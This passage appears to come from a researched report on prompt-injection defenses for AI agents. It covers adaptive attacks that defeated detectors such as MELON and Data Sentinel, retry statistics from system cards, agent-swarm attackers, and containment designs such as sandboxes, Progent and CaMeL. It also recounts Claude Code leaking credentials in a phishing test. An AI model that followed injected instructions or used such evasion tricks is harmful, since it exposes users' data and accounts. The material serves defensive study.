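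That average is a poor measure of the effect of adaptation, because most of the defenses had already failed. Without any defense, the unrevised pop-ups succeeded 89.3% of the time with one type of agent and 92.0% with the other, and most defenses barely changed those rates. Adaptation made a large difference in only a few cases, most clearly with SnapGuard, a screenshot detector, where success rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for the agents with the extra list. SnapGuard's good initial result was partly luck, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on the image's visual complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger.

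### Why the pattern recurs

These defenses failed partly because developers fit them to attacks they already know. Attackers look for inputs unlike the ones the defender prepared for, so this does more harm here than in most machine learning, where next month's photographs of cats will resemble last month's. Several defenses that Zhang and colleagues tested reduced attack success to nearly 0% against an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious request, but not against pop-ups that hid it. Attacks also change when nobody is targeting a particular defense. In each quarter of 2026, Chen and colleagues found combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal that were new to their collection, 133 in all by late September.

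Another weakness of detectors is that they are usually neural networks themselves, so the methods that fool the main model can fool them too. Carlini and Wagner found that, of the ten detectors they tested, those built from a second network were the least effective. Nasr and colleagues later saw the same weakness with language models, even when they combined several detectors.

Injections are even harder to detect in text, because a successful one may look like ordinary business writing. One that passed the Protect AI detector read like a note about company policy on rescheduling meetings. A detector strict enough to stop it would probably also stop many genuine notes. Zhang and colleagues found this tradeoff when they retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. Attack success on the unrevised pages fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9%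 for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other.

A detector run as a separate check can still catch unadapted injections that the agent would have obeyed. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models both to classify pages and to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to look for attacks.

Defenses that rely on a secret fail for a different reason, because the attacker often doesn't need to learn the secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it, so the system rejects the text. Nasr and colleagues found wording that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The model still repeated the key but switched to the attacker's task. This wording was easier to find because the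 attack's score included the checking model's probability of outputting the key, a probability that an outsider normally couldn't see.

The evidence against MELON is stronger. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the outside text. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense, because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the real run. When given full details of MELON, it soon found a general trick, which was to tell the agent to ignore the injection if its task was to summarize. That raised success to 95%. Defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients had failed in much the same way, since they hid information that attackers were using without fixing the underlying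 weakness.

Defenders also have the harder claim to prove because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A defender who stops after testing a few attacks will tend to overestimate the defense, as Carlini and Wagner would have if they had given up after their first attempt on the randomized detector.

### Defenses that held

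Two approaches from image classification have kept their promises, within limits that their designers stated. One is adversarial training in the form proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its average error small. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst picture an attacker could produce:

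minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel changes by more than ε

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The inner maximum is an attack. The program changes the pixels to increase the error, limits each pixel's total change to ε, and repeats. It then trains the network on the result and attacks again, so the network always trains against attacks on its current version. Training on a stored set of attacks prepares the network only for those attacks.

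When Athalye and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, changing each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, it still labeled 47% of small color images correctly. This didn't contradict what the method's designers had claimed, but the network still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on normal images and doesn't protect against kinds of change it wasn't trained on.

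The other approach is certification, which replaces testing with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify every copy and take the most common label. A small change to the picture barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a label that wins by a wide margin. If the label wins on at least a share p of the copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

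R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. An attacker can know all of this and still not get around it.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against changes of total size below 0.5. That limit is so small that changing one color value of one pixel by half its range reaches it. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, even ones people wouldn't notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" on certified defenses. The attack makes changes that exceed the certified size but still look natural, so the model mislabels the image even though the theorem still holds.

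Neither approach carries over easily to prompt injection. Both need a precise limit on what the attacker may change, such as ε, but someone who writes an email can put anything in it. Adversarial training also needs a strong attack that takes little enough compute to run inside the training loop. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG makes about 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimize a single string of 20 tokens. Developers have tried versions that need less compute. Data Sentinel trained its detector against simulated attacks with a similar minimax formula, and WARD hardened its detector against adaptive attacks in text. Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel, and WARD barely hindered the pop-up attacks of Zhang and colleagues, even before any adaptation.

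### Whether the choice of targets inflates the record

If attackers choose weak defenses to break, a long list of broken defenses doesn't tell us much about the rest. Failed attacks also make less interesting papers, so some defenses may have survived attempts that nobody published.

The older studies are fairly safe from the first worry. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors, and Athalye and colleagues took every accepted paper at one conference that fitted their criteria. Seven of the nine defenses in that second sample relied on obfuscated gradients, which is a reasonable estimate of the rate among such defenses that year. The other two were both forms of adversarial training. Later samples are less systematic, because Tramèr and colleagues, and Nasr and colleagues, selected defenses to illustrate a variety of techniques. Nasr and colleagues also left out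 CaMeL and similar designs that plan first, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. The 12 defenses they broke therefore provide evidence about lowering attack success, but hardly any about limiting damage.

The attackers were also unusually skilled. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three image studies and of the one by Nasr and colleagues, and few criminals have that much experience. But Zhan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues worked separately from that group and also found large increases in attack success, in some cases using only a language model that revised its own attempts.

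The defended systems may be a bigger source of bias, because many of the defenses were academic prototypes, several of the agents ran on small models, and companies that sell agents usually combine several layers of protection. The best-trained models resist attacks for longer. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 was 30.66% overall: 40.57% when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, and 7.90% when the attack had to change something outside the conversation, such as a file or a message. However, these attackers stopped after 64 attempts, while Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800.

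## What a low success rate is worth when attackers can retry

Attack success rates aren't directly comparable when the attackers had different numbers of attempts. Converting a rate from one number of attempts to another requires an assumption about how the attempts are related, the simplest being that they are independent.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and knowing the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

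P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a filter stops 99% of injections, p is 1%. An attacker who sends one email has a 1% chance, one who sends ten has a 9.6% chance, and one who sends 100 has a 63% chance. To find how many attempts the attacker needs for a given chance P, solve for n:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 1%, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success by the 69th email. A filter that lets through only 0.1% postpones that to the 693rd. So cutting p to a tenth forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts, but as long as p is above zero, an attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly succeed eventually.

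### Measured curves

Developers often publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts in a system card, a report on a model's testing that accompanies its release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan. Thousands of expert attackers had refined their attacks on leading models in a public arena, and Gray Swan selected the ones that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With p at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

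Narisetty and colleagues attribute this curve to Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. But the card's figures for Shade, which come from attacks on the model in coding tasks, are much lower, at 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

The table compares these and later results with the formula. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, the Opus 4.7 figures from Anthropic's post on containing Claude, and the Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. All the models were tested without Anthropic's additional safeguards, though GPT-5.6 Sol may have had OpenAI's.

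| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
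| Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

In every row, retries helped the attacker less than the formula predicts. The Opus 4.7 row is weak evidence of this, because "about 0.1%" could mean 0.05%, and the formula would then predict 4.9% over 100 attempts. Anthropic describes those 100 attempts as adaptive, although its Opus 4.5 card describes the benchmark as a fixed collection of attacks.

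By mid-2026, Claude models scored so well on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that Anthropic stopped reporting their results on it. Gray Swan developed its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, with AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. The new benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios.

In a post on prompt injection defenses, Anthropic reports that an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment had a 1.4% success rate against Opus 4.5 in a web browser with improved safeguards. That figure is the share of individual attacks that worked, not the chance of a break-in after 100 attempts. If those attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 76%.

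### Why attempts are correlated

Opus 5's computer-use result shows most clearly why the formula overestimates attackers' success. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. About 15 succeeded, all in one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

When p varies between tasks like this, the formula with the average p overestimates how many tasks the attacker will break in n attempts at each. The attacker breaks the easy tasks early, and further attempts on them add nothing to the count. This holds however p varies, because (1 − p)^n is convex in p, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average p. But the average p understates the danger for a user whose task is easy to break.

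Jain, Hartmann and Li found large differences of this kind in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

The outcomes of similar attempts on the same task are also correlated. The phishing prompt that made Claude Code steal credentials worked in nearly every run, so someone who saw it work once could expect it to work again. An injection that the model detects as an attack may fail just as reliably, and small changes to the wording may not help. Attackers do better with more varied ideas. When Jain and colleagues pooled the attacks written by three language models, they found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best single model produced.

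Because of these correlations, a safeguard may affect the success rate per attempt differently from the number of scenarios an attacker can break. In the coding test, Anthropic added probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With Opus 5, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios broken fell from 13 to 4 out of 40. With Claude Mythos 5, the rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11. That rise may be due to chance, but it is a reason to report both numbers.

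### How attackers improve between attempts

The formula also assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so p can rise over time.

Jain and colleagues measured how much extra rounds increase attack success. In their benchmark, a language model attacks, reads the defending model's response and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker can't wear it down in conversation and can gain only by choosing better attacks. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. A constant 1% chance per round would give 14%, so repetition alone would not explain the highest result. This comparison is rough, though, because the first-round rates rest on very few successes.

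A larger study from Google DeepMind, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), gives the attacker more help. Sixteen agents worked together on each injection, in eight teams of two. Each team started with a different strategy, and each agent could test 20 candidates on the target, for a maximum of 320 queries. The agents posted notes for each other and could look up the best candidates found so far. They also saw a score for how close each attempt came, with partial credit if, for example, the target called the right tool with the wrong values.

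The 100 test scenarios were synthetic. In one, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the agent to record a blood pressure reading. When the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tested, the older Gemini 3.8 Flash still resisted in 34% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 10% after the maximum number of queries. As the target, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% after 150 queries and in 66% after the maximum.

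The attacker had broken 34% of the scenarios against Argon by the end, compared with the 26% or so expected if the odds per query had stayed constant. After the first 150 queries, 87 scenarios remained, and the attacker broke 21 of them in the next 170 queries even though they should have been the harder ones. With only 100 scenarios, some of this may be chance, but we would expect it if the agents were learning from each other.

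The attacker's ability mattered even more than the number of queries. In the main comparison, attackers running on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash didn't break any scenarios against Argon within 150 queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of scenarios when the attacker ran on 3.8 Flash, but only 34% when it ran on Argon. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was better at disguising the attacker's tool call as a step that the user's task required.

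Attackers can also learn from one victim how to attack the next. In a separate test, Argon attacked 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies. 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when Argon couldn't save what worked, and in 5% when Argon could reuse successful strategies in later scenarios.

These figures probably overstate the risk of serious harm to users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' external defenses. They also chose mostly harmless attacker goals, because a model might refuse a harmful action even after an injection had misled it. They argue that the test is still relevant because an attacker could build a harmful action out of harmless steps. A smaller test used AgentDojo's malicious goals against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its external defenses on. The swarm, limited to 25 queries, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios.

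### Raising the attacker's costs

A defense that attackers can eventually beat may still be worth having if beating it costs more than they would gain. An attacker who pays c for each attempt and gains V from a success makes money, on average, only if

p × V > c

The smallest prize worth attacking is therefore c / p. Cutting p to a tenth raises that minimum tenfold. Most inboxes hold little that a stranger can turn into money, so that increase may be enough to protect them, even though a determined attacker could still get in.

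The best recent evidence that training can raise these costs comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*. They set out to improve MetaSecAlign, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues had broken. It trains a model to prefer a response that carries out the user's task over one that obeys the injection. To preserve the model's other abilities, it also keeps the new model close to the original. But the original model obeys injections, so this holds back the training. SecPO instead compares the new model with the way the original responds when the injection is absent:

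loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x_inj) / π₀(y₊ | x_clean)] − β log [π(y₋ | x_inj) / π₀(y₋ | x_clean)] )

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new model and the original model, respectively, give a response. The response y₊ does the user's task, y₋ follows the injection, x_inj is the input with the injection, and x_clean is the same input without the injection. The constant β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. MetaSecAlign's loss is identical except that it has x_inj in all four places.

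The other change was adversarial training. For each training example, a language model made 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on the current version of the model being trained. Running many searches in parallel kept the time to 18 hours on 16 graphics processors for a small Llama model. Chen and colleagues then reused the stored injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The protection carried over to three attack methods that the researchers had not used in training, whereas in image recognition, training on stored attacks had prepared a network only for those attacks.

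The search attack from Nasr and colleagues, with up to 800 attempts per task, succeeded on 81.3% of 80 AgentDojo tasks with the original Qwen model, 78.8% with MetaSecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The SecPO figure is 7 tasks out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%. The SecPO model still completed 90.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original.

Successful attacks also became more expensive, costing an average of $0.88 against the original model, $5.92 against MetaSecAlign and $34.90 against SecPO. These averages leave out the cost of failed searches, which matters more as failures become more common. If failed searches cost the same per query as successful ones, an attacker who spent the full 800 attempts on every task where the attack failed would pay about $18 per success against MetaSecAlign and about $1,300 against SecPO. Half of the successes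 against SecPO took no more than 96 queries, so giving up at that point would bring the cost below $300 per success.

SecPO is good evidence that training can withstand adaptive attacks, but its developers ran all these tests themselves. The AgentDojo search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its injections, and the swarm study suggests that a stronger attacker might do much better. Most of the injections that still succeeded presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task, the kind of disguise Argon excelled at.

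### Giving defenders time to notice

Failed attempts can give an attacker away. Suppose each failure leads, with probability d, to the defender noticing and shutting the attacker out for good. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the attack with probability (1 − p) × d, or leaves the attacker free to try again. Even with no limit on attempts, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

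p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p is 1% and the defender notices one failure in ten, the attacker has a 9.2% chance of eventually succeeding. Lowering p to 0.1% reduces that chance to 1.0%. This prevents most of the break-ins, whereas without detection the same improvement would only delay an attacker who kept trying.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own tests, where the attacker gets many attempts and can optimize directly against the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

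The argument works only if someone can see the failures and keep the attacker out. A company that scans incoming email may notice 50 variations of the same strange invoice but miss an injection that its agent reads on somebody else's website and ignores. An attacker who can switch to a new email address can start over. Someone who practices on a private copy of the product can make hundreds of attempts before the defender sees the first one. Practice on a different model can help too. Attacks that Shade had developed on earlier models still broke 13 of the 40 scenarios in the coding test of Opus 5.

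Defenders may also have little time to respond after a successful attack, because users don't always see anything wrong. On DTaP, another benchmark of agent tasks, Chen and colleagues counted 140 successful attacks on the SecPO model. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task.

Combining several defenses can make p very small. Anthropic's auto mode pairs the probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In a browser test that allowed ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, attackers succeeded in 71 scenarios against Mythos 5 without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Zero out of 129 is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2% per scenario. The attacks also came from a curated set, so an attacker who had studied auto mode might do better.

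### When a low rate is not enough

A cost of $1,300 per success would protect an account holding $500, but not the business owner's $20,000 account in the earlier example. It would hardly deter someone who wants a company's source code or customer records. Attackers choose their targets, so those willing to pay for hundreds of attempts will tend to choose the targets where a success is worth the most.

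Attack costs are also falling. Chen and colleagues released a cheaper version of the search attack, which uses MiniMax-M3.1-Flash to write injections and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to judge them. Running it on all 80 AgentDojo tasks costs less than $200, even if every search uses all 800 attempts. If it broke the same seven tasks against SecPO as the expensive version, each success would cost less than $29, and SecPO would lose most of its deterrent effect even though the attack success rate would be the same.

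AI companies can slow this down by training their models not to write attacks. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not refuse. They suggest that defenders could keep an advantage if defenders alone had access to the strongest attackers for training. The swarm study gives this some support. Within 150 queries, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded in about 3% of scenarios when attacking Gemini 4 Argon, while Argon succeeded in 13% when attacking itself. But this advantage lasts only until attackers get models as capable as today's Argon, and Kurakin and colleagues expect injections to become more sophisticated as models improve.

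Scale can make even a single attempt worthwhile. An injection on a public web page reaches every agent that reads the page, with no extra work for the attacker. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the attacker can expect 20 victims on average. If the agents all run on the same model and have similar tasks, their outcomes may be correlated. The average is then still 20, but the injection may fail against nearly all of them or work on thousands.

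## How damage limits work

More attempts help an attacker only if some wording of the attack can succeed. Programmers found a fix for SQL injection that works however the attack is worded, and developers now use a similar approach in many of the limits they place on agents.

### The SQL precedent

Suppose a website lets visitors look up invoices by supplier, and an attacker types a database command in place of a supplier's name. Many programmers responded to such attacks by sanitizing the input, which means removing suspicious characters from it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), called such techniques brittle and warned that attackers can frequently bypass them.

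A parameterized query avoids the problem by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text. The site's code first sends a command with a gap for the supplier's name. The database interprets the command, then puts the visitor's text into the gap. If that text contains a command, the database just searches for a supplier with that text as its name. MySQL, a widely used database program, added this feature in 2004.

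The fix works only where programmers use it. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. But the 2024 warning followed a campaign that exploited one such flaw in a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organizations. Still, someone can find and correct a missing parameterized query. Willison (2025) argues from this that developers should want a fix that works every time when applied correctly, rather than settle for one that works 99% of the time.

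The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because it interprets the owner's request and the stranger's email together. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably makes current models separate instructions from data.

The model's output is easier to control. A tool call has a name and a few arguments, such as a payee and an amount, so ordinary code can read it and refuse it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces security at tool calls for this reason. Such a check limits what a misled model can do but, unlike a parameterized query, doesn't stop the attacker from misleading the model.

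### Limits on the environment

The simplest damage limits restrict the agent's surroundings without examining what the agent is trying to do. Stealing a secret takes two steps, reading it and sending it out, and a developer can block either one.

The developer can block the reading by running the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system refuses access to files outside an approved set. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it simulates a computer with its own operating system, and an attacker who takes over that system is still inside the simulation. The developer keeps passwords and keys outside the sandbox or virtual machine and gives the agent at most a temporary token with narrow rights. The developer blocks the sending with network rules that allow outbound connections only to approved addresses.

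Read-only access protects data from damage. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more broadly if the agent can only read a database than if it can also write to one that a live product depends on.

Some actions are part of the agent's job, so the developer can't forbid them but can limit how often they happen. If the email assistant may send r messages an hour and the owner notices a compromise after t hours, the attacker can send at most r × t messages. At 20 messages an hour for eight hours, that is 160 messages, which may be enough to reach every customer the owner has. A delay can also make an action reversible. If the payment software holds each transfer for a day, the owner can cancel a fraudulent one, but only if they check the queue within that day.

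### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these limits differently in each of its three main agent products, depending on what the agent needs to access and how well its users can judge its actions. Willison (2026) welcomed the company's account of the limits because sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

Claude runs code for the chat service claude.ai in a container, a walled-off space for running programs, on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that stands between the program and the server's operating system. The files last only for the session, and the code can't access the user's computer. An attacker who takes over the code gets very little, but the agent also can't work directly on the user's files. The container limits only the code, so the connectors that the service can call to link Claude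 to outside accounts, such as a user's email, need separate limits.

Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer, where it needs the project's files and the command line. Anthropic first had it ask permission for every write, command and network connection, and later added a sandbox that cut those prompts by 84%. The sandbox uses operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files and write inside the project folder, but it has no network access by default. However, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can get a command run without them.

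Because office workers often can't judge whether a command is safe, Anthropic runs Claude Cowork in a virtual machine. On the user's computer, the machine can access only a folder the user picks and a settings folder. The user's passwords stay outside the machine. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, with full access, or with permission to write but not delete. A compromised Claude could still damage the work in any folder it can write to.

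At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond, even to help fix the problem. Anthropic changed the design so that the part that plans and talks to the user runs outside the virtual machine, and only the part that runs code stays inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach.

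In a phishing exercise in February 2026, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Because the prompt came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials folder out of Claude Code's reach.

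The three designs would protect those credentials to different degrees. The container on Anthropic's servers can't access the employee's files, and Cowork's virtual machine doesn't contain the credentials folder unless the user shares it. Claude Code's sandbox allows it to read files, so only the network rule would protect the credentials unless someone had also blocked access to the folder.

### Limits on combined powers

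An assistant that can't read private files or contact anyone is safe but not very useful. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) suggested restricting the combination of powers an agent holds. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data by injection, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions and the outside communication carries the private data out.

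A user can assemble all three by accident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. A single tool can also provide all three. GitHub's official MCP tool could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open the user's private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The makers fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data got out, which is a damage limit. People who combine tools themselves don't have that option, and Willison advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether.

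Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

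Meta applies this to an email assistant under attack by someone who wants the contents of the inbox. If the developer removes A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. If the developer removes B, it works in a test environment that holds nothing sensitive. If the developer restricts C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

The choices differ in how much they guarantee. Removing A lowers the chance of a compromise but doesn't limit the damage if one happens, and trusted channels can carry attacks too. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic staff posted the working prompt in their internal Slack, and then someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Having a person approve each draft doesn't cap the damage either, and Meta warns about users who confirm blindly. Only removing B or restricting recipients in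 code reduces the worst-case damage regardless of what the model outputs.

An agent's powers can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access but no private data, then permanently gives up the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Anything it read on the web is still in its prompt, so the developer would also have to stop it from altering those systems.

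### Checking each tool call

An assistant that reads strangers' invoices and pays them from the company account has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. To let it work alone more safely, a developer has to restrict its individual actions. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a way to do this in computer systems, the reference monitor, which checks every access against a policy. In Narisetty and colleagues' summary of his requirements, no access may bypass the monitor, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

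In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools. Progent, from researchers at the University of California and the National University of Singapore, is a fairly pure example. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow a payment only if the payee is a listed supplier and the amount is at most $2,000. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule covers. It normally sends the model an explanation of the refusal, so the agent can continue with the user's task.

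These conditions, like the $50 limit on a shopping cart, apply to one call at a time, so a monthly cap needs separate code that keeps a running total.

Writing rules for every request by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. It may later propose changes in light of what the tools return. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

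1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read mail and post messages. This expands the policy and needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the policy model into proposing permission to send email, the change is again an expansion and needs approval.

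Progent doesn't rely on a model to tell an expansion from a narrowing. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether P′ would allow any call that P would not. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval. An approver can still make a mistake, and developers can set Progent to approve every expansion automatically.

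Shi and colleagues approved policy updates automatically in their main tests. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. When they froze the initial policy, the rate was 2.5%. Updates made the agent safer even with automatic approval because nearly all of them narrowed the policy. Only 6% expanded it, and when a person reviewed those updates and the initial policy, no attacks succeeded.

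On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, which would probably have confused people too.

Progent also worked well with models trained to resist injections. It cut the attack success rate against an agent running on MetaSecAlign from 4.8% to 0.3%. But all these rates come from static tests, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product.

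### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Progent checks the contents of a tool call but doesn't track where they came from. If the owner asks the assistant to reply to a supplier, a rule can restrict the recipient, but the message might contain an ordinary answer or the owner's bank statements. To tell these apart, the software has to track data as it moves through the agent.

Willison proposed a first step in April 2023, the two-model design he called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the tool calls and never receives untrusted text, which goes only to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code passes data between them by storing each result under a name, such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then instruct that code to send "summary 1" to the owner's accountant without receiving the summary's text.

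Even if an injection can't add a step to the plan, it can do harm by changing a value. In one example from the formal analysis *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and the plan sends it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) raises the same problem for an email assistant, where a quarantined model that drafts a message could hide sensitive data in it or pass further injections on to the user's coworkers.

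CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds checks on the data. Willison wrote that it repairs a flaw in his own design, and he illustrated it with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". It handles such a request in roughly these steps:

1. The planning model, which sees the request and descriptions of the tools but no untrusted data, writes a short program in a language much like Python. The program fetches the meeting notes, has the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
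2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores the answers without showing them to the planning model.
3. As it runs, the interpreter records the provenance of each value, meaning which sources it came from, along with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. For an email, the policy may require that the recipient has permission to read everything in the message.

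If text planted in the notes replaces Bob's address with a stranger's, the program still runs the same steps. The interpreter then finds that the stranger isn't allowed to read the document, so it sends the message only if the user approves.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first of these protections control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the program runs, but it can't create a branch that the planning model didn't write. The policies protect against the other danger, false or stolen values inside a legitimate plan. A developer who sets up CaMeL without policies gets only the first protection.

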